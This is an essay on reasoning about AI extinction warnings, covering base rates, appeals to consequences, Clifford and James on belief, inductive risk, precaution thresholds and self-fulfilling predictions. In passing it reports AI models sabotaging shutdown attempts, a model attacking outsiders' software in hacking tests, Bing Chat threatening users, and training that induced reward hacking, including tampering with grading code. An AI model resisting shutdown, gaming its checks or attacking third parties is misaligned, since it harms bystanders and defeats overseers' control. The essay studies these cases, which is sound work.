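Suppose that people have historically sounded the alarm 90% of the time when a danger was real and 80% of the time when it wasn't. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and should raise a credence of 10% to only about 11%. Such a poor record makes an alarm nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety. A reader whose credence rose from 10% to 40% because of such alarms should go back to about 11% after studying the record, but the record gives her no reason to drop to 1%.

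It could also do so if she based her prior on past prophecies. If fifty people had predicted the end of the world and all of them had been wrong, the coin rule would give the next prophecy 1 chance in 52, or about 2%. But survivors would find such a record however high the risk had been, which is also the problem with Gold's remark that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Warnings of smaller disasters would make a better test, because people survive to count the ones that come true. The usual list also mixes very different claims, and we can't learn much about a machine that can hack from Socrates's worry about memory. *Memetic Judo #1* fairly calls the argument valid but weak, a rule for people who haven't yet looked at the evidence.

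It helps to ask why each failed prediction was wrong. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply, and that hunger and disease would hold it down. The population has since grown about eightfold, and most people eat better. His theory had fitted earlier centuries fairly well, but it failed because farming and birth rates changed in ways that nothing in those centuries suggested. Anyone who trusts a 12,000-year trend to continue should worry about the same kind of change.

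Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that this "Y2K bug" would make them break down when 1999 became 2000. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the code. People still argue about how much the repairs mattered, since countries that did less also came through well. To the extent that they did, the warning was correct and people prevented the disaster by acting on it.

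A warning can seem wrong only because it came early. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an untested drug. His doctor warns him that 100 mg might be dangerous, but he takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Surviving the first three doses didn't prove her wrong, because she had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

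He did learn something from surviving them, however. Suppose there was at first a 50% chance that the drug was harmless at any dose, and a 10% chance each that the smallest lethal dose was 100, 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 mg. After he survives the first three doses, the chance that the drug has a lethal dose falls from 50% to 29%. But the chance that the next dose will kill him rises from 10% to 14%, because he has ruled out the smaller lethal doses. If AI might have a similar threshold, each more powerful model that does no great harm should make people less sure that the threshold exists, but no less careful about the next model.

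## Do the bad effects of a claim count against its truth?

Suppose the doctor's warnings had made the untested drug famous, and thousands of people had bought it out of curiosity. She might well regret having spoken, but it would still be true that 1,000 mg would have killed her patient.

Gary Marcus thinks warnings about AI have backfired in much this way. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written after Coxon appeared on Cooper's television programme, Marcus (2026) says that a decade of "Doomer" talk has on balance made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Each time someone warns that AI will kill us all, he says, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He considers this concentration of power highly dangerous in itself, and thinks helping OpenAI and Anthropic to grow may prove one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

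Suppose he is right about the money. A reader might conclude that AI won't kill everyone, that nobody should believe it will, or that people should stop saying so. Drawing the first conclusion would be an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of inferring that a claim is false because believing or saying it has bad effects, or true because the effects are good. The other two may also be mistaken, but they are about what people should believe or say, and effects might be relevant to that.

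Marcus doesn't commit the fallacy, because he has separate reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon. He thinks doomers underestimate people and know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines. He has also never seen any of them explain convincingly how a superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing everyone. These are arguments about the evidence, though the last one shows only that a step in the doomers' case lacks support. But he doesn't think AI is safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* (2025), his advice about Yudkowsky and Soares's book was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he called for more regulation.

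Readers can easily conflate his two arguments, however. According to the subtitle of his post, a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse, which combines a verdict on the claim with a complaint about its effects. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour's essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, has a similar summary, in which an "extinction fantasy" distracts from the damage AI is already doing. This complaint depends on the verdict, because few people would call a warning about extinction a distraction from smaller harms if they thought extinction was likely. The distraction therefore can't be the reason for calling extinction a fantasy.

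### What the money shows

Someone might put the risk that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10%, and then learn that warnings have brought the AI companies billions. The warnings would have attracted investors just as well if the danger were imaginary, so the news has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves her estimate at 10%. The fright that Hubinger's post caused also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

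If she hadn't realised how much money the companies had, the news might raise her estimate. The money pays for larger models and a faster race, and Marcus says none of the safety work doomers have sponsored has led to a demonstrated solution. Suppose the risk is 10% with the funding she had imagined and 12% with the funding the companies actually have. She should then raise her estimate to 12%, and someone who decides the claim is false because it enriches the companies has lowered theirs when they should have raised it.

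Warnings can also reduce the risk they describe. If they frightened governments into signing and keeping a treaty against superintelligence, the risk would fall. The estimate changes in these cases because the money or the treaty affects what people build, whether or not anyone likes the result. If the warnings had enriched only bunker makers, Marcus might disapprove just as strongly, but nobody would have a reason to change their estimate of the risk.

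Marcus's premise better supports a lower estimate of AI risk as an argument from modesty. He doubts that doomers have thought through the consequences of their own actions. If they misjudged what their warnings would do, their judgement about harder questions deserves less weight. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't weaken any argument that a reader has checked for herself.

Other critics question the companies' motives, saying that they issue warnings because warnings are profitable. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.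 Coxon resigned two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This evidence counts against a plot, but it doesn't answer Marcus's complaint, which is about results. Amodei's career fits that complaint rather well, because he has feared superintelligence since 2013 and now runs one of the leading AI companies.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall noticed that left-leaning critics reflexively answered Coxon by saying that the industry was just trying to scare them. He thought they might be right, but that the answer fit their existing assumptions too well.

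### Useless and true

Coxon's critics also complained that his warning was no help to anyone. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what people are supposed to do. He named no project that anyone could shut down, no leader who should resign and no law that would help. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who predicted that such vague warnings would lead to "terrible policy". These criticisms were slightly unfair, because Coxon had urged other researchers to call for different conditions. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026), which is hostile to him, describes him calling on television for domestic and international regulation and a slower pace.

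Even if he had offered no remedy, that wouldn't make his claim false. A patient diagnosed with an incurable disease can't conclude that he is healthy because nothing can be done. In the case of AI, the lack of a remedy is even part of the argument for worrying, since a good plan would reduce the danger. Hubinger wrote in his reply to Coxon that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to".

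Forlini also complained that Coxon gave no proof, and this complaint does concern the evidence. She wanted emails, screenshots, or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. If leaders had often ignored warning signs, someone who had worked at both companies might well have described a case, unless he felt bound by confidentiality. Coxon's silence is therefore slight evidence against his charge that the companies are reckless, but it has hardly any bearing on what a superintelligence would do. Forlini never suggested that he was wrong about the danger. She called the issue incredibly serious and hoped that his lack of detail would make it easier for other insiders to speak.

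### False implications and unwelcome ones

The word "consequence" causes some of the confusion. It can mean an effect of believing a claim, or something that has to be so if the claim is true. Compare these arguments:

- If the claim is true, X is true. X is false. Therefore the claim is false.
- If people believe the claim, X will happen. X is bad. Therefore the claim is false.

The argument from a false implication is valid, and scientists often use it. If someone claims that Mythos 5 attacks outsiders whenever it has a hacking task and an internet connection, the claim implies that it would have done so in all 43 of AISI's runs. It did so in nine, so the claim is false. The claim gave what AISI observed a likelihood of zero, which reduces its odds to zero whatever they were before. The argument from bad effects lacks a step like this, because nothing connects X being bad with the claim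 being false.

An implication can also be unwelcome without being false. If Hubinger is right, many clever and likeable people work on a technology that has more than a one in ten chance of killing their children. A reader may feel that this can't be true. She has no argument if she only means that it would be dreadful, but she does if she means that people rarely behave that way, and she can look for evidence about how people behave. Marcus thinks that many of these people do believe the risk is that high and have found ways to justify carrying on.

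The American philosopher William James gives an example of the same distinction in *The Will to Believe* (1896). A leading biologist told him that even if telepathy were real, scientists ought to band together to keep it suppressed, because it would undo the uniformity of nature and other things they need for their work. Because he said "even if", the biologist was giving a reason to suppress telepathy that would be just as good if telepathy were real. He could instead have argued that telepathy conflicts with well-tested laws and is therefore probably not real, which would have been a reasonable argument from a false implication.

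### Believing something because it helps

Someone may accept all this and still think people would be better off not believing in extinction from AI, because the belief frightens them and enriches the wrong companies. Is that any reason not to believe it?

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), would have said that the bad effects of a claim don't count against its truth. He imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was never very well built. The owner has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, and trusts in Providence, until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths. He would have held him just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because the evidence gave him no right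 to his belief. Clifford concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

In Clifford's other main example, which is less famous, people are too ready to raise an alarm. Agitators on an island accuse the teachers of a certain religion of stealing children to convert them. The agitators are sincere, and they do all they can to ruin respected citizens. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have discovered this by inquiring fairly. An AI executive who talks himself into believing that his product is safe resembles the shipowner, while someone who, without investigating, accuses him of gambling with people's lives resembles the agitators.

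This standard is severe. Clifford says that a busy man with no time to study a question "should have no time to believe", which would leave most of Coxon's readers without an opinion. They could still act, because Clifford thinks we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. The shipowner, for example, could have ordered an overhaul without believing that anything was wrong.

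Clifford defends his rule by its consequences. He argues that people who believe things for comfort become credulous, that their friends then stop taking care to tell them the truth, and that a society that loses the habit of testing things "must sink back into savagery". He is judging a habit by its effects, though, and never treats the effects of a belief as evidence that it is true or false.

James thought Clifford was so afraid of believing falsehoods that he forgot the value of believing truths. It was like a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James held that our hopes and fears may decide what we believe, but only when the choice is:

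- live, meaning that both answers seem possible to the person choosing
- forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing
- momentous, because the stakes are high or the chance won't come again
- impossible to settle on intellectual grounds

James's main example was religion. Extinction from AI is momentous, and it is live for many people, though not for Hamiel. But nobody has to believe either that AI will kill everyone or that it won't, since a person can put the chance at 10%. Evidence also bears on the question, even if it doesn't settle it. James wrote that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth" and should usually keep weighing the reasons on both sides. He assumed that scientific questions can nearly always wait, which may not hold for AI. Even so, a government that has to decide now whether to restrict AI can act on an estimate of 10%.

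James's best cases are those in which a belief helps to make itself true. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists before anyone else backs him up. If they all believed that the whole carriage would rise with them, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. An agreement between AI companies to slow down might work the same way. (Alexander quotes Amodei saying in 2017 that he hoped rival organisations would cooperate on safety.) The agreement might have perhaps an 80% chance of holding if every company expects the others to keep it, and perhaps 10% if they all expect cheating. Trust could then reduce the danger. But an observer who says 80% is relying on evidence about what the companies expect of one another, and would be foolish to say it merely because she wants the agreement to hold. Trust also can't change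 facts that don't depend on it, such as whether a training method will work.

### A million dollars to believe that grass is blue

More recent philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with believing something for its benefits. Pamela Hieronymi, in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, distinguishes constitutive reasons for a belief, which concern whether the belief is true, from extrinsic reasons, which concern whether it would be good to have. The blog post *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005) illustrates the distinction with a bribe. If someone offers you a million dollars to believe that grass is blue, the offer gives you an excellent reason to want that belief but no evidence that it is true.

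In *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, a later defence of this view, Hieronymi (2013) treats a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. Someone who believes that grass is blue has answered yes to the question of whether grass is blue. The money bears on a different question, whether it would pay to believe it. Many philosophers instead define a reason as anything that counts in favour of an attitude. The money counts in favour of the belief, so they have to explain why it still seems to be the wrong kind of reason. On Hieronymi's account, Marcus's point about funding bears on whether the warnings have done the world any good, not on whether AI will kill us.

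Thomas Kelly, who also defended the total-evidence view of disagreement, argued in a 2003 paper that evidence gives people reasons to believe things even when believing them serves none of their goals. In his example, a woman is looking forward to a film and doesn't want to know how it ends, but a stranger who has seen it tells her. Believing the stranger only spoils her evening, yet she still has a good reason to do so.

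Susanna Rinard argues in *Equal Treatment for Belief* (2019) that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" If good effects can be a reason to take a walk, they can also be a reason to hold a belief. Her view is simpler than its rivals because it needs no separate rule for beliefs. It also handles some cases in which evidentialism, the view that we should believe things exactly as strongly as the evidence supports them, can seem heartless. A dying man might spend his last week more happily if he believed that his estranged son had forgiven him, and it isn't obvious that he should follow the evidence instead.

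The usual objection is that nobody can believe things for such reasons. James, who was sympathetic to faith, admitted that a man can't make himself certain that the two one-dollar bills in his pocket add up to a hundred dollars. But people can influence their beliefs indirectly. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers to take holy water and have masses said until they came to believe, and Clifford's shipowner came to believe what he wanted with less effort than that.

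Rinard may well be right, but the risk would stay the same. Suppose a hundred shipowners each have a ship with a 10% chance of sinking, according to the evidence. If they all persuade themselves that the chance is 1%, they will sleep better, but about ten of the ships will still sink.

A shipowner needs an honest estimate of the risk to work out whether he would benefit from believing a more comfortable one. Suppose he has no insurance and would lose £1,000 if the ship sank, while a £50 overhaul would remove the danger. (Like Clifford's shipowner, he leaves out the passengers.) If he believes the ship is safe, he will skip the overhaul. At an honest estimate of 10%, this saves him £50 and loses him £100 on average, so the belief makes him £50 worse off. At a comfortable estimate of 1%, he loses only £10 on average, so the belief seems to make him £40 better off. He can't use the comfortable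 estimate to check whether he should believe it, because assuming it's true makes the belief look beneficial. A government that wanted its citizens to stop worrying about AI, for the sake of their peace of mind or the economy, would also need an honest estimate of the risk to know how much harm their calm might do.

### When the alarm is useful

People who are alarmed about AI can make the same mistake in reverse. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, which is a reason to care about even a small chance of it, but not to think the chance is bigger. If a 1% risk of death for a whole village of a thousand turned out to be a 1% risk for everyone on Earth, the expected deaths would rise from ten to about 80 million, but the probability would still be 1%.

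Pascal didn't make this mistake, though he is often blamed for it. As James retells the wager, reason can't show whether God exists, and a person should bet on God even if there is only one chance in an infinity, because the prize is infinite. Pascal treats the prize as a reason to bet but doesn't claim that it improves the odds. James objected that the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, could offer infinite happiness on the same terms, and Pascal's readers would ignore him. If the size of a promise or a threat made it more probable, we would have to believe whoever promised or threatened the most. Likewise, the hope that AI will cure diseases may be a reason to accept some danger, but it doesn't make the danger smaller.

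Fear of extinction might also lead people to do something about it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a temptation among advocates of AI safety to embrace the book because anything that draws attention to the risk must be good. Scott Alexander and another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended it to general readers although they were much less certain of its main premise. That isn't a fallacy, as long as the book's usefulness doesn't make them surer that it is right. The reviewer objects that the details matter, since slightly different stories of how AI takes over call for different research and policies. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about how the danger would arise, the fear they inspire could win support for measures that don't prevent it.

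## When do consequences properly matter?

Governments have to choose among measures against AI before anyone is certain how dangerous it is, so they need to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends partly on what would happen if they were wrong. Calling a claim false because of its effects is a fallacy, but effects can properly determine how probable a claim has to be before anyone acts on it.

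In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we don't need to be as sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, weighed by how bad each error would be.

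Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine, for example, might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of acceptance would suit both. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has to accept that 99% is correct. Jeffrey answered that being 99% confident of something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence.

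Jeffrey's division of labour would clear up some of the confusion about AI. "AI is dangerous" can mean that a catastrophe is likely, or that it is unlikely but the speaker finds even a 2% chance intolerable. "AI is safe" is just as ambiguous. When Hubinger gives a figure, listeners can decide for themselves whether the risk is tolerable.

But scientists also make risky choices long before they have a probability to report, as Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The more borderline cases a pathologist counts as tumours, the more dangerous dioxin looks. A pathologist who has to choose can reasonably ask whether overstating the danger would do more harm than understating it.

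Researchers who test AI models face borderline cases too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored answers from models that earlier researchers had trained on narrowly harmful material. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge did the scoring and how it treated answers at the cut-off. Anyone who gives a government only one of these figures has made part of the decision that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the government. Researchers can publish the whole range, as Gupta and colleagues did, but they can't do that for every small choice in a long study.

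In a 2009 book, Douglas allows values to help decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but not to take the place of evidence. Because a mistake could kill people, a researcher may demand stronger evidence before calling a model safe, but she can't treat those possible deaths as evidence that the model is unsafe.

### Do the stakes affect what we know?

Some philosophers think that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jason Stanley discusses a well-known example in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday, sees long queues and decides to come back the next day, because she remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, we would probably say she knows that the bank will be open. But if she must pay an important bill there before Monday, her memory no longer seems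 enough for her to know this, because banks sometimes change their hours.

Her evidence and the probability that the bank will be open are the same in both cases. On this view, a person could be 99% sure that AI won't kill everyone and still not know it, because a 1% chance of extinction is too high to ignore. Someone who is 99% sure that it will might not know it either, if acting on that belief meant giving up a technology that could save many lives. "You don't know that" may be a fair reply to either of them, but it doesn't show that 99% is the wrong probability.

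Many philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment and say that Hannah knows in both cases, though higher stakes give her a good reason to check. For *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and colleagues put a similar story to people in many countries, and raising the stakes made little difference to whether people said the character knew. This dispute hardly matters for decisions about AI, because both sides agree that Hannah should check before relying on her memory when the stakes are high.

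### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule gives the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of a precaution that would remove the risk entirely. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

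p > C / L

If a catastrophe would do 50 times as much harm as the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. Someone who lowers their estimate from 90% to 50% out of respect for people who disagree should still take it. If the precaution would do 60% as much harm as the catastrophe, the threshold rises to 60%, and the same change in estimate reverses the decision.

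So whether humility matters to a policy depends on which estimates lie near its threshold. If we ignore the differences in what they were estimating, Yudkowsky at 99.5%, Hubinger at 10% and Bentham's Bulldog at 2.6% should all take the precaution that costs 1, and the tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38%, should not. Only Yudkowsky should take the one that costs 30. Hubinger and Bentham's Bulldog should make the same choice in both cases, even though Hubinger's estimate is about four times as high.

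For cheap precautions, the sceptics' confidence matters, although critics usually ask believers to be humbler. The sceptic who moved from 0.1% to about 1.1% by giving Hubinger's judgement a little weight also passed the 1% threshold for a precaution costing 0.5. For expensive precautions, such as a long worldwide ban on more capable AI, the believers' confidence matters more.

The rule also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy. A government that can't tell whether the risk is 5% or 50% still knows enough to take a precaution that is justified at any risk above 2%. But if its estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, it can't tell whether the risk is above that threshold.

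Most real precautions only partly work. If a precaution removes a fraction r of the risk, its benefit is r × p × L, and the threshold rises to C / (r × L). A precaution that costs 1 and removes half the risk has a threshold of 4%. If it removes only a tenth, the threshold is 20%, which is above Hubinger's estimate if we take his figure as exactly 10%. A precaution that costs 30 and removes half the risk has a threshold of 120%, so it would not be worth taking even for someone certain of doom.

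Precautions can also create risks. A ban in one country might hand the lead to a more reckless developer in another. If a precaution adds a to the probability of catastrophe, it is worth taking when

r × p × L > C + a × L

If the precaution that costs 1 and removes half the risk also adds one percentage point of risk, the threshold rises from 4% to 6%. For people who count all future generations among the losses, L is so large that C hardly matters, and the test is whether the precaution removes more risk than it adds (r × p > a). Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably add more risk than it removes. Caring more about the future can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on what restrictions would do.

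### Is a 1% chance enough?

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to show how little one has to believe to take AI risk seriously. The writer complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the danger, it is hard to tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it is not. In terms of the rule, the first view is a disagreement about p and the second is a disagreement about the threshold.

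The writer argues that people will develop superintelligence sooner or later, that we should allow at least a 1% chance of its arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive long afterwards. The writer concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but leaves open what form they should take.

The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If it would cause extinction in a fifth of cases, the risk of extinction is 0.2%. A precaution that removed this risk would be worth taking only if its downsides were less than 0.2% as bad as extinction. Because extinction would kill everyone, a great deal of safety research would easily meet that test, provided it worked, but some much more drastic measures might not.

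One reader disputed p, arguing that superintelligence has far less than a 1% chance of arriving in any given decade and that current language models aren't a step towards it. The reader also argued that even at 1%, more safety work would be a poor investment, because companies and governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. This more interesting objection is about r. If research can't reduce the risk at all, r is zero and the research isn't worth paying for, however likely a catastrophe is. But Järviniemi and colleagues learned a good deal about why Mythos 5 misbehaved by studying the model itself, and later Claude models attacked outsiders far less often in the same scenarios. Unless those models had merely learned to recognise the tests, this is some evidence that work on existing systems can make them safer, though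 not that it would work on a superintelligence.

### Rules that produce evidence

Politicians often say they will regulate AI once there is evidence of harm. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get.

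AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI risk and choose what to release. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the failure. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a disaster without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle had flown successfully many times before Challenger broke up.

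Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is about process. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents. When they compared countries in February 2025, Britain and Canada had achieved only one of the 15, a government institute for AI safety.

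The decision rule shows why this makes sense. Suppose the precaution costs 30 and would prevent a loss of 50, so it is worth taking only if the risk is above 60%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% does nothing and faces an expected loss of 25. If a perfect test could tell her in advance whether the catastrophe was coming, she would pay 30 in half of cases, or 15 on average, so the test would be worth up to 10 to her. It would be worth 3 to someone at 90%, who would take the precaution without it, and only 0.2 to someone at 1%. Information is worth most to people near the threshold. No incident report is a perfect test, but one may be well worth paying for even to people who reject the precaution itself.

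Casper and colleagues also point out that companies selling tobacco and fossil fuels spent years demanding more evidence, and that a doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act against smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair reason to be wary of the motives behind such demands, but it relies on cases where the danger turned out to be real. People have presumably also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be imaginary, and nobody blames them for it. Casper and colleagues have a better argument about the burden of regulation. A registration rule that covers too many companies creates some unnecessary paperwork, which they reasonably consider a small burden.

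Developers also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information these rules produced persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses.

### Weak evidence, strong words

People who think action is urgent may be tempted to overstate the evidence. Gupta and colleagues think that researchers who study human-like misbehaviour in AI, such as deception or a drive for self-preservation, often do this. For example, in one experiment some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers then found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

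Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Researchers who train a model on harmful advice and find a similar rate therefore can't attribute all of it to the harmful content. Gupta and colleagues also tested detectors meant to identify deception from a model's internal activity. These often raised false alarms when the model was being sarcastic or translating someone else's lie.

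They propose three levels of evidence, each of which supports a different claim:

| Level | What it shows | What it might justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What a model does in a given test | Monitoring, further study, disclosure |
| Functional | That the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use | Limits on deployment, outside regulation |
| Causal | Why the model does it | Strong assurances that a system will stay safe in new conditions |

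They add that the right level depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger, which is Rudner's point.

Gupta and colleagues consider the objection, citing Casper and colleagues, that these standards could delay action until it is too late. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify safeguards such as incident reports. They say that acting on uncertain evidence is sometimes right, but "describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled is not". They fear that overclaiming would draw effort away from real weaknesses and damage safety researchers' credibility.

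AISI's findings about Mythos 5 illustrate this distinction. The model's attack on a stranger's software project is enough reason to restrict how people use such a model, but it doesn't establish that the model wanted power. A campaigner who says it did has gone beyond the evidence, even if the restrictions she wants are sensible. A company that fixes the behaviour and announces that the model is now safe makes the same mistake, since safety in new conditions is the hardest of these claims to support.

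### Predictions that change the outcome

So far, consequences have mattered only in deciding how much evidence to ask for. They can also affect whether a prediction is true, if making the prediction changes what happens.

The sociologist Robert Merton described one way this happens in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton noted that people who believed the rumour would cite the failure as proof that they had been right all along.

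A prediction can also make itself false. The philosopher Karl Popper discussed a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Anyone who believes it will sell on the third day, so prices fall early and the forecast is wrong. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. In the Greek legend, Oedipus's parents abandoned him as a baby because of a prophecy that he would kill his father, and this led to him doing so.

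A warning is meant to prevent what it predicts. If a passenger shouts "You're going to hit that deer!" and the driver brakes in time, we wouldn't call her warning a false alarm. She meant that they would hit the deer if the driver did nothing, and that was true.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the condition explicit. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a different claim from "everyone will die", and a successful warning affects them differently. Leaving aside other causes of extinction:

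P(everyone dies) = P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies | someone builds it)

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of the conditional claim and thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence. She should then put the risk of extinction at 72%. If governments agree to a ban that cuts the chance of anyone building it to 5%, the risk falls to 4.5%, but she should still be 90% sure of the conditional claim, because the ban is not evidence against it.

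If nobody builds superintelligence and people are still here in 2100, their survival won't show whether the warning was correct, because we would expect it whether or not superintelligence would have killed us. Y2K was easier to judge because some countries did fewer repairs, and people could see what happened in those countries. No such comparison is possible for superintelligence if one builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone. Critics are right that waiting can't refute a warning that people heeded, so the case for the warning has to rest on tests of the mechanisms, such as how training shapes goals.

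Warnings can also change the probability that superintelligence would kill us if someone built it. If fear of AI leads to much better alignment methods, someone might later build a superintelligence that kills nobody. This would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, which is about systems built with methods and understanding like today's. Good research could, however, falsify the broader claim that superintelligence will kill us whenever it arrives.

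Forecasters who announce an unconditional probability have a harder problem. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% ought to account for how people will respond to warnings, including his own. Suppose the risk would be 20% if he said nothing, and falls by half a percentage point for each point he announces. If he announces 20%, the risk falls to 10% and he has overstated it. If he announces 13.3%, the risk falls by about 6.7 points to 13.3%, and his forecast is correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a figure exists as long as people's response varies smoothly with the forecast.

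Governments may not respond so smoothly. Suppose they ignore any figure below 10% but act on anything higher, and the risk is 15% if they do nothing and 3% if they act. If Hubinger announces 9%, they do nothing and the risk is 15%. If he announces 15%, they act and it falls to 3%. No single estimate he announces can be right, but he can avoid the problem and tell governments much more by announcing that the risk is 15% if they do nothing and 3% if they act.

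### Do stories about bad AI make AI bad?

Warnings about AI might come true in a more direct way, because language models learn from text and some of that text describes AI turning against people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking Thorstad criticised, suggested that a model learning to predict blog posts about AI with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself.

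Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He finds it suspicious that the misbehaviour researchers now see so closely resembles what earlier writers predicted. Those writers may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned from the predictions. There is at least one fairly clear case of a model learning this way. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception.

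*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from early 2025 by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an earlier test of the idea using documents the researchers wrote themselves. They trained models on texts that claimed Claude often games its tasks to earn a higher score but contained no examples of it doing so. In the largest model, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while texts claiming that Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5%. More realistic later training almost entirely removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the code that marks the model's work, but some milder ones remained.

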